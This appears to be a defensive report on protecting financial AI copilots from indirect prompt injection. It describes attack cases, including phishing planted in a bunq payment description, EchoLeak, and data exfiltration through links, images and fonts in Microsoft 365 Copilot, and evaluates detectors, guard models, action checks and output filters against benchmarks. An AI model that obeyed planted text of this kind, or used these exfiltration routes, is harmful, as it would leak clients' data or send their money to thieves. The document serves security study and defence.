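# Securing AI copilots in finance with output filters, provenance checks and limits on actions

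## How a financial copilot works and how planted text misleads it

A copilot is an AI assistant that reads a worker's email, files and business records and answers questions about them in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue the text it receives. Many copilots can also use software tools to send messages, share documents and, in a bank or finance department, prepare or release payments. Banks put similar assistants in their customer apps.

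Much of what a copilot reads comes from outside the firm, including supplier invoices, emails from strangers, and the description lines that people fill in when they make bank transfers. An outsider can plant instructions in this text, and the copilot may follow them while working for its legitimate user. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. A prompt is the text that goes into a model, and the attack is indirect because the attacker never types anything into the copilot. The attack can leak confidential data (exfiltration), produce a false answer, or send money to the wrong account.

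Nobody has found a way to make a language model immune to planted instructions. Firms therefore put controls around the model, such as detectors, output filters, checks on where a text came from, limits on the model's tools and human approval. Each control acts at a particular stage in the handling of a request, and many of its strengths and weaknesses depend on that stage.

### What happens to a request

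Suppose an analyst asks a copilot, "What did the client say about our fee?" The model itself has no information about this client, so before it answers, conventional software searches the analyst's mailbox, her shared folders and any business systems the firm has connected for the passages that best match the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The search runs under the analyst's own permissions, so the copilot cannot open any file that she cannot open herself.

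That permission check keeps one employee's copilot out of another employee's files, but it doesn't check who wrote the text. A stranger's email in the analyst's inbox passes because she has the right to read her own mail, and an attacker can make the search more likely to pick it up. The researchers who found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, wrote their email to match many likely questions, as the software developer Simon Willison describes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025).

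Next the software combines the developer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, the analyst's question, the retrieved passages and often the earlier conversation into one long text. The model receives the text as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and generates a continuation.

If the continuation is an answer, the application displays it, usually with formatting and links and sometimes with images. If the request calls for an action, the model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a function and fills in its inputs. The surrounding software reads the tool call and executes it with whatever rights the firm has granted, so the model doesn't move money directly. The software then appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there. This loop can repeat many times for one request.

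Some tools only look things up. Others, called state-changing tools, alter something outside the conversation or send data out of it, by paying, emailing or sharing a file. State-changing tools are the obvious danger, but look-up tools are also useful to an attacker because their results enter the model's context during the task, after any check on what the user originally typed.

### Why the model cannot keep instructions and data apart

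Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. Websites keep their records in databases, which they control with commands in a language called SQL. Careless programmers used to paste a visitor's input straight into the command, so an attacker who typed a fragment of SQL into a web form could make the database run it. The fix is the parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's input separately, so the database never executes the input.

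A language model has no separate channel of that kind. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explained why in the centre's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The model only predicts the next token from the text so far. The words "pay this invoice" become the same tokens whether the analyst or a stranger typed them. Developers can mark outside text, and model makers can train a model to give precedence to its developer's and user's words. Both measures make a planted instruction less likely to take effect, but they only change the probabilities within that same prediction, so neither gives the guarantee that a parameterised query gives.

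David C prefers a comparison with the "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges manipulates into misusing them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises that they may be a poor fit for systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", now considers it a bad name. In a Hacker News thread that tvissers (2026) opened under the title *A €0.01 bank transfer could compromise a banking AI agent*, he wrote that he had borrowed from SQL injection because the cause was the same. He had assumed the same fix would work, but nearly four years of attempts had not produced it. Another commenter held that the best current models handle the division between a developer's text and a user's text very well, and blamed applications that feed in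 raw outside content. A third sketched a model with separate sets of tokens for instructions and data. Training such a model would be difficult because models learn from internet text, which isn't labeled that way. A future design may get around this, but a firm that deploys a copilot today has to plan without it.

Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would leave a gap, because text can mislead the model without containing any instruction. For example, an email can state a false account number that the model then uses in a task the user requested.

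### The two-cent transfer at bunq

bunq is an online bank in Amsterdam with more than 20 million customers. Its assistant, Finn, dates from December 2023. According to bunq (2025), Finn handles around 97% of all user support activity, and the question it answers most often is "How much did I spend on groceries this month?" Nobody can answer that without reading the customer's transactions, and each incoming transaction carries a description that somebody else wrote.

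The security company Blue41 tested what an attacker could do with that description, as Vissers and Van hamme (2026) report in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*. The attacker sends the customer €0.02 and puts the planted text in the description field. The attack requires no malware and no access to the customer's phone. Later the customer opens the banking app and asks the assistant something routine, such as to show recent transactions. The assistant fetches the records, including the two-cent transfer, and the description enters the model's input with the rest. The model's answer then follows the planted text. In the demonstration, the customer saw what looked like a request from the bank to confirm their identity again. It was phishing, an attempt to trick a person into handing over login details.

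This is worse than a phishing email because the message appears inside the bank's own app, comes from the bank's own assistant, and can refer to real transactions.

bunq already had guardrails, meaning automatic checks for suspicious text. A crude injection would have triggered them. The researchers wrote theirs to blend in with ordinary payment data, so the description looked harmless on its own, and the harm appeared only when the assistant combined it with the customer's question and the rest of the context. The remedies that Blue41 discussed with the bank acted at several other points:

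- keeping transaction descriptions away from the model when a question does not need them
- marking data more clearly as data
- restricting outbound links
- watching the assistant for abnormal output

Vissers and Van hamme write that they and bunq then confirmed that the repair worked.

Blue41's account calls for some caution because the company sells monitoring of AI agents and its post leads up to the case for monitoring. The post describes a controlled demonstration, reports no theft from a real customer, and does not say how often the planted text succeeded. bunq appears to have published no account of the flaw, and Blue41 replaced the bank's name with "a leading European bank" in a later version of the post. The account is still believable because each step is something the assistant routinely does for legitimate reasons. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* describes a similar case,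 in which researchers misled another banking assistant through a payment reference and an uploaded PDF.

The demonstration produced only a misleading message. Finn may be able to do more than send messages, since a customer case study by the AI company Anthropic describes a system at bunq that can process documents and carry out complex banking operations at users' request. Vissers and Van hamme say that, in general, the risk grows with what an assistant can do.

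### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) offers a quick test for whether a copilot can leak data, based on three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could have written, and a way to communicate with the outside. A copilot with only two of these is fairly safe against data theft. If it reads confidential files and can send messages but never sees outside text, an attacker has no way to plant instructions. If it reads outside text and can send messages but holds no private data, there is nothing to steal. If it has all three, an attacker can plant text that directs it to fetch private data and send it out.

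The test is harder to pass than it sounds. A link that the user clicks or an image that the screen loads can carry data to an attacker's server, even if the copilot has no email tool. A single connection can also supply the whole trifecta. A mailbox holds private correspondence, receives mail from strangers and can send mail out, so an office copilot that can both read and send email is in a dangerous position from the start.

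A financial firm's private data is worth stealing. Client files hold identities, balances and holdings, which are useful for fraud and which the firm has a legal duty to protect. A deal adviser's folders may hold the price and timing of an unannounced takeover, and a trader who learned of it early could profit illegally. That leak would do damage even if the information stayed inside the firm, because banks must keep their advisers' knowledge from their own trading desks. Payment details let a criminal write a very convincing false invoice.

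A false answer can do damage even without a leak. The FINOS *AI Governance Framework* (2026), a catalogue of risks maintained by members of the Fintech Open Source Foundation, lists injection through retrieved content as one way an assistant's answers can go wrong. It adds that wrong answers are particularly harmful when a confident tone and the institution's branding make them look authoritative, an effect the bunq demonstration exploited.

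Willison's test covers data theft but not wrong payments. To cause a wrong payment, an attacker needs no secrets, only planted text and a copilot with a payment tool. Criminals have already tried this on AI agents that browse the web. According to the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, the security company Zscaler documented two active campaigns in which hidden text on malicious websites caused agents to make unauthorised payments. The entry's summary is AI-generated and relies on Zscaler's findings, so it is weak evidence of how large the losses were.

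### The Marlow Print payment

An invented case makes it easier to compare controls. A payments analyst asks her copilot to pay the latest invoice from Marlow Print, a regular supplier, for €48,200. The copilot finds the email thread, which contains Marlow's message with the invoice attached, a few replies, and an email in which an attacker gives a different account number for the payment.

To pay the invoice, the model has to write a tool call with a payee, an amount and an account number. The analyst named the payee, and the amount is on the invoice. She didn't give an account number, so the copilot has to take one from the thread, which now contains two. If it uses the attacker's, the firm sends €48,200 to a thief, and the money is hard to recover once the thief has moved it on.

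The account number is what security engineers call a sensitive parameter, an input to a state-changing tool that can do harm if its value is wrong. The analyst did want to pay this supplier this sum, so a control that only checks whether the copilot's action fits her request won't catch the fraud. The attacker's email may also contain nothing that reads like a command to an AI. It can be the same letter about new bank details that fraudsters have been sending to human clerks for years. A careful clerk phones the supplier before changing the details, but a copilot won't make a similar check unless somebody builds it in.

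Suppliers do sometimes change banks. If Marlow Print had really moved its account, the email with the new number would be correct, and a copilot that ignored every such message would send the money to a closed account or fail to pay. So the firm cannot treat outside text as worthless, since the copilot is there to read it.

### Measuring attacks and controls

Researchers test copilots in simulated workplaces, where they can plant text without anyone losing money. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has four such workplaces, including a bank, and combines 97 ordinary user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. The banking suite has 11 tools, 16 user tasks and 9 attackers' goals. One of its user tasks, paying a bill from a text file, resembles the Marlow Print request.

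In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) made a harder suite of 60 tasks and 560 attack cases, set in shopping, software development and daily life, with banking tools available in all three. The tasks average about seven steps and force the copilot to revise its plan. Each also includes a harmless third-party instruction that the copilot needs to follow. They designed the tasks this way partly because AgentDojo's tasks seldom require any of this.

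The user in the Marlow Print case doesn't specify the account number, which is typical of such tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026) classifies AgentDyn's 60 user tasks by what the user leaves unsaid, and lists 30 as leaving a parameter unspecified.

Three figures recur in the results. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal:

attack success rate = attacks that reach their goal ÷ attacks attempted

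Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the copilot completes correctly. Debenedetti and colleagues measure it both with and without an attack. Under attack, they count a task as solved only if the attack also caused no side effects. In the Marlow Print case, a payment to the attacker's account counts towards the attack success rate, and a payment to the right account despite the attacker's email counts towards utility under attack. If the copilot gets confused and pays nobody, it counts towards neither. Each number means little without the other, because a copilot that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but completes no tasks.

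The false-positive rate belongs to controls that block or flag things. It is the share of harmless items that the control wrongly stops:

false-positive rate = harmless items blocked or flagged ÷ all harmless items

A rate of 1% sounds small, but a team that receives 2,000 harmless emails a day would see 20 of them flagged, every day.

A low attack success rate can also reflect a model's incompetence rather than its resistance to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues found that among the models of 2024, more capable ones tended to be easier to attack. They suggest that this is because a weak model often fails at the attacker's task just as it fails at the user's. Even when the success rate is low, an attacker may succeed by trying many times. If each planted email has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 100 of them has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about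 63%, of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a message that fails once may fail every time, but an attacker can also learn from failures and rewrite the message. Debenedetti and colleagues allow for part of this by sometimes running several attacks on the same case and counting a success if any of them works.

AgentDojo judges outcomes with fixed program code that inspects the simulated world afterwards, for instance to check whether money has left the account. Some other benchmarks use a second language model as the judge, which Debenedetti and colleagues avoided because the planted text might hijack that model too. The suite has grown since its launch. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations of task and attack, so scores from different years do not always cover the same cases.

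### Where each control acts

Limits on the copilot's tools and permissions are set before the analyst types anything, and they determine whether it can make payments and how large those payments can be. Checks on the origin of emails apply when the attacker's message arrives and again when the search retrieves it. Sensitivity labels, which are machine-readable marks of how confidential a file is, determine which documents may enter the text given to the model, and data loss rules use the same labels when something is about to leave the firm. A detector scans the retrieved thread before the model receives it, and some detectors examine the tool call that the model writes afterwards. When that tool call contains an account number, a provenance check can compare the number with the firm's own record of the supplier before any software executes the payment. Human approval happens at the same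 point, when a person reviews the payment details. Output filters check the model's answer before it reaches a person or another program, and a filter that blocked unapproved links might have stopped the false message at bunq. Logging covers the whole sequence, from the analyst's question to the bank's confirmation.

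## Detectors that look for planted instructions

A detector is a model or rule that checks a text, or an action the copilot is about to take, for signs of an attack. In the Marlow Print case, the firm could scan the email thread, cut it down to the few facts needed for the payment, or check the payment the copilot proposes.

Most detectors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also stops more harmless text. The false-positive rate therefore means little without recall, the share of attacks that the detector catches:

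recall = attacks flagged ÷ all attacks

### Classifiers that scan incoming text

A classifier is a model that has learned from examples to sort texts into categories, here attacks and ordinary content. Microsoft's classifier, Prompt Shields, looks for indirect prompt injection, which Microsoft calls cross-prompt injection attacks. Microsoft (2025) says it trains the classifier on known injection techniques in several languages and updates it as new ones appear. When Prompt Shields flags a text, the application has to block it or take some other defensive step, and the firm's security team can receive an alert.

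Microsoft describes Prompt Shields as a probabilistic defence, meaning that it makes attacks less likely to succeed but will miss some. Where they exist, Microsoft prefers deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model does. However, it regards deterministic detection of planted instructions as an open research problem. The guardrails at bunq missed an attack in a payment description that looked ordinary, and the EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's own classifier.

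False alarms are at least as much of a problem. Several research teams have tested small classifiers built on the language model DeBERTa. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) tested one in front of a copilot running on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, using AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. The success rate of AgentDojo's strongest built-in attack fell from 26.5% to 4.1%, but the share of tasks the copilot completed with no attack under way also fell, from 61.9% to 39.2%. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that a DeBERTa classifier wrongly intervened in 61% to 65% of harmless tasks.

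The result was more extreme on AgentDyn, where the copilot has to follow some harmless instructions from third parties. *ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack success rate of 1.4% with Protect AI's DeBERTa classifier, but utility under attack was only 0.9%, so the attacks failed mainly because the copilot completed almost no tasks.

These false-positive rates are per task, and a task involves several texts. If a classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless texts and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 30% of tasks that involve seven harmless texts (1 − 0.95⁷). A vendor's per-document rate will therefore understate how often the detector interrupts users.

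Microsoft's researchers also developed TaskTracker, which checks the model's activations rather than the text's wording for signs that the model has drifted from the user's task. Activations are the internal numbers a model computes while processing a text. A firm that rents its model from an outside provider usually has no access to them.

### Spotlighting

Spotlighting leaves the detecting to the copilot's own model. The software marks outside text so that the model can recognise it as data, and the developer's standing instructions tell the model not to obey anything inside the marked text. Microsoft traces the technique to a paper by its researchers in March 2024 and now offers it as part of Prompt Shields. It has three modes:

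- Delimiting puts a randomised marker before and after the outside text.
- Datamarking inserts a special character throughout it, for example between every two words.
- Encoding rewrites the text in a standard code such as base64, which the model can decode but which looks nothing like the user's request.

Microsoft notes that the modes differ in how easy they are to implement, how well they prevent injection and how much they disturb the task.

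Independent tests of delimiting have been disappointing. Yu and colleagues found that it reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's strongest stock attack from 26.5% to 23.3% on gpt-oss-120b, and from 22.2% to 13.2% on Llama 3.1 70B. Both models completed slightly more ordinary tasks with delimiting than without it. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o, one family of attacks succeeded more often with delimiters (48.6%) than without them (33.2%). Wang and colleagues tested spotlighting on AgentDyn and found that the attack success rate fell from 51.1% to 48.2%. Yu's and Zhang's teams tested only delimiting, so their results provide little evidence about datamarking or encoding.

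Better marking would not solve the Marlow Print problem. The genuine invoice and the attacker's email both come from outside, so the software marks both, and the copilot still has to take an account number from one of them.

### Guard models on financial tasks

A guard model is a language model that classifies a conversation as safe or unsafe. *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three guard models on financial work, along with ten general models acting as the financial assistant.

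FinVault has 31 scenarios, including loan approval, cross-border remittances and checks for money laundering. Each is a sandbox with its own database, permission rules and audit log, so researchers can see whether an attack changed a record or moved money without inferring it from what the assistant wrote. The scenarios contain 107 vulnerabilities drawn from real regulatory cases. Compliance violations make up 35% and fraudulent approvals 28%, and the rest are bypassed permissions, leaks and evasion of audits. For example, an attack in the remittance scenario succeeds if the assistant splits a large transfer into small ones to stay below the reporting threshold.

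For each vulnerability, compliance and security specialists designed attacks, a language model generated variants, and experts checked the results. The test set contains 856 attacks, using eight techniques for each of the 107 vulnerabilities. It also includes 107 harmless requests for measuring false alarms.

The assistants had no added defence in the main test. The middle column gives the average attack success rate. In the last column, a vulnerability counts as exploited if at least one of the eight techniques worked.

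| Model | Attack success rate | Vulnerabilities exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 86.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 42.3% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 35.6% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 27.1% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.6% | 55.1% |
| Gemini-Flash-Preview | 23.6% | 53.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 20.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 26.2% |

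The last column is closer to a bank's real risk, since a fraudster who fails with one technique can try another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average, but an attacker who tries all eight techniques could exploit about a quarter of its vulnerabilities.

Attacks that told a plausible story tended to succeed more often than technical tricks. On Qwen3-Max, assigning the assistant a role worked 64.5% of the time, while hiding the request in an encoding worked 41.1% of the time. Yang and colleagues attribute the low attack success rates on the two Claude models partly to caution, because these models tended to ask for clarification when a request was ambiguous.

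The paper also reports that insurance was the most vulnerable line of business, but that finding deserves little weight because the paper's list of scenarios puts automated review of insurance claims under credit, and a credit review for supply-chain finance under insurance.

The guard models did badly:

| Guard model | Attacks flagged (recall) | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 61.1% | 29.9% |
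| Llama Guard 3 | 37.4% | 43.9% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 22.1% | 12.1% |

Llama Guard 3 flagged a larger share of the harmless requests than of the attacks, which is worse than random guessing. This is probably partly because Meta built the Llama Guard models to recognise general categories of harmful content, such as non-violent crime and breaches of privacy, whereas a request to approve a loan above the customer's limit reads like office work. GPT-OSS-Safeguard, which had a policy written for finance with categories such as unauthorised operations and social engineering, raised fewer false alarms but missed almost four attacks in five. Yang and colleagues consider Llama Guard 4 the most practical of the three, but it still stopped 32 of 107 legitimate requests, which few finance departments would tolerate.

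FinVault is an imperfect test of planted text because Yang and colleagues define an attack as a hostile user request. Many of the 856 attacks are things that a dishonest customer, or someone posing as a colleague, would type into the assistant. These attacks matter for a bank's customer app, but they reach the model by a different route from instructions planted in an email that the copilot retrieves for an honest analyst. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the table does not show how a 2026 model would perform.

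### Passing on only the fields a task needs

Yu and colleagues' own method usually does not have to recognise attacks. They observed that tools return far more than the copilot needs. A copilot that needs an email address may retrieve a whole contact record, including a description and comments where an attacker can write. The address has to follow a fixed format, so a planted instruction would not fit.

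The Tool Result Parsing method works in two steps. Before the copilot calls a tool, the software prompts the model to specify the expected data, their format and the limits on their values (an age, for example, should lie between 0 and 120). When the result arrives, a separate request to the model extracts the data that match, and the copilot receives only those data.

This doesn't work when the task needs a long passage, such as an email to summarise. For those cases, Yu and colleagues add a module called CheckTool, which shows the passage to the model and checks whether the model responds with a tool call. A passage that only contains information shouldn't cause one. If it does, the software rejects the passage or has the model remove the words that triggered the call.

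When parsing ran first and CheckTool second, the strongest stock attack succeeded in 0.5% of cases on gpt-oss-120b, 0.1% on Qwen3-32B and none on Llama 3.1 70B. But the share of tasks completed without an attack also fell, from 61.9% to 48.5% on gpt-oss-120b and from 83.5% to 45.4% on Qwen3-32B. Parsing alone left Qwen3-32B at 63.9%, so much of its drop came from CheckTool. Yu and colleagues found that stronger reasoning made the module worse, because the model more often mistook normal data for a trigger and deleted something the task required.

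They also admit that the parser lets through an attacker's data if it has the expected format, which is a serious gap in finance. If a user asks the copilot to pay a doctor and a planted record gives the attacker's address as the doctor's, the parser extracts that address and passes it on. The attacker's account number in the Marlow Print thread would get through in the same way.

### Checking the action the copilot proposes

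A detector can also wait until the copilot proposes an action, and then ask what caused it. Zhang and colleagues designed AgentSentry to find out by experiment. Each time a tool returns some text, the software saves the state of the conversation and reruns the model from that point without executing anything. In one rerun it replaces the user's request with a fixed question about whether the retrieved text tries to control the assistant, and the model quotes any passages that do. The software deletes those passages and reruns the model with the user's real request. If the proposed action disappears along with the passages, they probably caused it. The score for this comparison is

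dependence = share of reruns proposing the action with the full text − share proposing it with the cleaned text

In the published tests, AgentSentry used one rerun of each kind, so the score was either 1 or 0. It raises an alarm when the score is positive and the action the planted text calls for also disappears after cleaning. Other rules cover a gradual shift over three successive steps and a planted action that appears late.

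In one AgentDojo case, a user asks the copilot to schedule a lunch, and the description of an existing calendar entry tells the assistant to read and forward unread email. The copilot looks up a contact and then creates the event. AgentSentry allows both actions, although the planted text is already in the conversation, because the copilot still proposes them when that text is removed. Next the copilot proposes to read the unread email. AgentSentry blocks this action because the copilot no longer proposes it without the planted text.

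AgentSentry then continues the task from the cleaned text. In the office suite with Qwen3-Max, the copilot completed 92.3% of attacked tasks when AgentSentry repaired the conversation, but only 55.4% when it ended the task at the alarm.

With AgentSentry in place, none of the 949 attacks in the current version of AgentDojo succeeded against any of the three models that Zhang and colleagues tested (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-Max). They calculate that the true success rate could still be as high as 0.39%. AgentSentry wrongly intervened in two to five of 97 harmless tasks, depending on the model. It did less well in a separate set of longer workflows, where the planted text had to survive many steps or came in pieces from several sources. In these, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded, and AgentSentry disturbed 9 of 96 harmless workflows. The reruns also increased the average time for harmless AgentDojo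 tasks with Qwen3-Max from 17 seconds to 38.

Wang and colleagues' ActGuard looks for the cause of an action more selectively. At each step, the copilot also predicts the one to three tools it is likely to use next. If it proposes a tool not on that list, ActGuard splits the outside text into short chunks, takes the five most relevant to the action and hides each in turn. It treats a chunk as suspicious if hiding it makes the unexpected tool less likely relative to the expected one. If the tool was on the list, ActGuard searches the earlier text to find where the values in the call, such as an address, came from. A second language model decides whether the suspicious chunks contain planted instructions. ActGuard masks those that do, and the copilot tries again.

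On AgentDyn, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the copilot's model, ActGuard cut the attack success rate from 51.1% to 2.1%. Utility under attack rose from 35.4% to 47.5%, close to the copilot's utility with no attack. Time per task roughly doubled, from 54 to 106 seconds. When Wang and colleagues removed the search for the source of values, attacks in AgentDyn's daily-life suite succeeded 24.5% of the time instead of 3.0%, because a copilot can use the expected tool with the attacker's values.

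Results also depend heavily on the verifier. With GPT-5-mini, 87.5% of the chunks flagged as malicious were malicious, compared with 69.0% for the older GPT-4o-mini. Utility under attack dropped to 24.0% with GPT-4o-mini because the software kept masking text that the task needed.

In the Marlow Print case, ActGuard would probably trace the account number back to the attacker's email, which a text classifier does not do. The verifier would then have to determine whether that email contains a planted instruction, and a polite letter about new bank details may not look like one.

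### Attackers who know the defence

Most of these results come from stock attacks, written before the defence existed. A criminal can study the defence and design an attack against it, which researchers call an adaptive attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against both prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to talk a model out of its safety rules). A low attack success rate on a fixed benchmark is therefore closer to a best case than to the rate to expect in use.

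The action checks have had some adaptive testing, but only by their own designers. Zhang and colleagues devised 36 attacks aimed at particular parts of AgentSentry. Nineteen worked on an undefended copilot, and AgentSentry stopped 17 of those. In the two that succeeded, the planted text stated a plausible false recipient as fact and contained no instruction. Wang and colleagues tried flooding ActGuard with copies of the same planted text and asking the verifier directly for a harmless verdict. Neither raised the attack success rate. Outsiders usually try harder than designers to break a defence. More than 800 people took part in a public contest Microsoft ran against injection defences, and Microsoft has released the more than 370,000 prompts from the contest for other researchers to use.

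Developers have meanwhile trained their models to resist planted text, and some publish the results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces the July 2026 figures from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5. An attacker succeeded in 0.2% of single attempts and in 2.0% of cases within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt figure was 5.5% for its predecessor Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios in which Opus 5 operated a web browser within Anthropic's own software.

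This is fast progress. The security firm Gray Swan had tested an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, with attacks it rated very strong. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt and 63% for 100. The two sets of attacks may differ, so the figures don't measure the improvement exactly, and a developer's figures for its own model need independent confirmation. Even at 0.2%, a determined attacker who sent one planted email to each of 1,000 employees could expect about two successes, if the emails were as good as the test attacks and every employee's copilot read one.

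Results also vary with the model's task. VentureBeat, citing the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reports that an attack failed in all 200 attempts when the model wrote code in a restricted environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, the attack had succeeded by the 200th attempt in 78.6% of cases. Anthropic's added safeguards lowered that to 57.1%, which is still too high for a firm to rely on them alone. Results for one use of a model are a poor guide to another, so a firm needs results for a copilot that reads email and makes payments.

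According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Microsoft advises organisations to assume it will happen and to design systems that contain the damage.

### What a detector does with 200,000 emails a day

A detector's false-positive rate has to be far lower than most people expect, because attacks are rare. Suppose a bank receives 200,000 emails a day, of which two contain planted instructions. It buys a detector with 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, much better than anything FinVault measured. Each day the detector produces

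true alarms = 2 × 0.95 = 1.9

false alarms = 199,998 × 0.005 ≈ 1,000

Only about one alarm in 530 is real. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. When nearly everything is harmless, even a small error rate on harmless items produces far more false alarms than real ones. The detector also misses an attack every ten days on average. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001%, or one harmless email in 100,000.

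Benchmarks understate the share of false alarms a detector would raise in practice because they contain so many attacks. Wang and colleagues' verifier was right about 87.5% of the chunks it flagged, but the test suite had 560 attack cases and only 60 ordinary tasks. In a real mailbox, where attacks are much rarer, its flags would be wrong much more often than right.

The bank now has to decide what an alarm should trigger. If the detector only flags emails for the security team, and analysts spend two minutes on each, 1,000 alarms a day take about 33 hours of work. Analysts who see more than 500 false alarms for every real one will also stop looking closely. Flagging alone doesn't protect anybody in time, since the copilot may read the email minutes after it arrives.

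Blocking works immediately and needs no analyst, but it keeps 1,000 legitimate emails a day from the copilot. A detector that looks for instructions will tend to block emails that contain requests, and in a payments department those are often the ones that matter. If the copilot doesn't disclose that emails were blocked, the analyst may unknowingly get an answer that leaves out the client's latest request.

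How disruptive a false alarm is depends on how much the bank blocks. Quarantining a flagged email hides it from everyone. If the bank withholds the email only from the copilot and tells the analyst, she can still open it herself and loses only a minute to a false alarm. A large bank may find 1,000 such false alarms acceptable. Security staff can then review only the flagged emails that coincide with something else suspicious, such as a new payee.

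Checking actions also produces fewer false alarms, because most emails never lead a copilot to act outside the conversation. If the bank's copilots propose 2,000 payments and outgoing messages a day, the same 0.5% false-positive rate gives 10 false alarms, which a small team can investigate properly.

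## Filtering links, images and other ways out

Any detector will sometimes miss a planted email, and the copilot may then collect confidential data as the email instructs. The attacker gains nothing until that data reaches a computer the attacker can read. Output filters are meant to block this last step. Most are ordinary code with fixed rules, so they don't have to judge whether a text looks suspicious. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* argues that this step is the only part of the problem where a vendor can realistically enforce a rule, since an office copilot reads private files and outside text by default.

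### How a web address carries data out

A web address begins with a domain, which determines whose computer receives the request. The rest is more or less free text, which the receiving computer uses to find the right page or picture and usually logs. Anyone who owns a domain can therefore collect data by reading their logs, if somebody loads an address that contains the data.

When an analyst asks a copilot what a client said about the fee, the text given to the model contains the client's name, the fee and perhaps the terms of an unannounced deal. If a planted email gets the copilot to add a link whose address ends with those details, clicking the link sends them to the attacker. The link text can be as ordinary as "full thread". An image is worse because the browser loads it without a click, which sends the data while the analyst sees at most a broken picture.

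Researchers have known about this flaw since 2023, when Embrace The Red reported it in Bing Chat, an earlier Microsoft assistant. Microsoft was the first vendor to fix it, followed by the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

### Filters on the screen and behind it

The most direct filter deletes any links and images in the copilot's answer that point outside the firm, but finding them all is hard. Copilots usually format their answers in Markdown, a notation that uses punctuation marks for headings, links and images, and Markdown has several ways of writing the same link. If the display software recognises a form that the filter doesn't, links written that way get through. A safer filter interprets the answer exactly as the display software will, then checks every address in the result. It also has to check the text before it is displayed. Most copilots show an answer while the model is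 still writing it, so a filter that waits for the full answer gives the browser several seconds to load an image.

With an allowlist, the software keeps only addresses on approved domains, such as the firm's intranet, so the firm doesn't need to know the attacker's domains. But someone other than the domain's owner may control a page on an approved domain. In 2025, Microsoft's allowlist for Copilot included every site under the domain of SharePoint, its document-sharing service. Any Microsoft customer can have a site there, so an attacker could get one by becoming a customer.

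Browsers can enforce an allowlist themselves. A website sends a content security policy with each page, listing the domains from which the browser may load images, fonts and other components. The browser checks each request for a component against this list, however the answer was written, so it can block an image that the link filter missed. The policy normally doesn't block links that the user clicks.

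The policy also has a separate list for each kind of component, and each application that displays the copilot has its own policy. The researcher at Embrace The Red took advantage of both facts in late 2025. Microsoft 365 Copilot had gained a preview pane for small web pages, and its filter removed ordinary images from them. It did not remove background images or fonts. The list for images differed between the chat application, SharePoint and Excel, and the list for fonts was looser still. In one demonstration, a user opened a malicious Word document and typed only a greeting. Copilot found a particular email in the user's mailbox and produced a page that requested a font from the researcher's server, with the email's text in the font's address. Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-24299, in March 2026. (CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalogue of software flaws.)

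Another filter stops programs from loading anything until the user asks for it. Chat applications fetch a thumbnail for each link, and email programs may load remote pictures. If this automatic loading is switched off, an attack that needed no click needs at least one. In the Word demonstration, the preview pane stayed closed until the user opened it, which should have had the same effect. The researcher then added to the planted text a request to show the preview, and Copilot opened the pane. A block on previews therefore must be a setting that the model cannot change.

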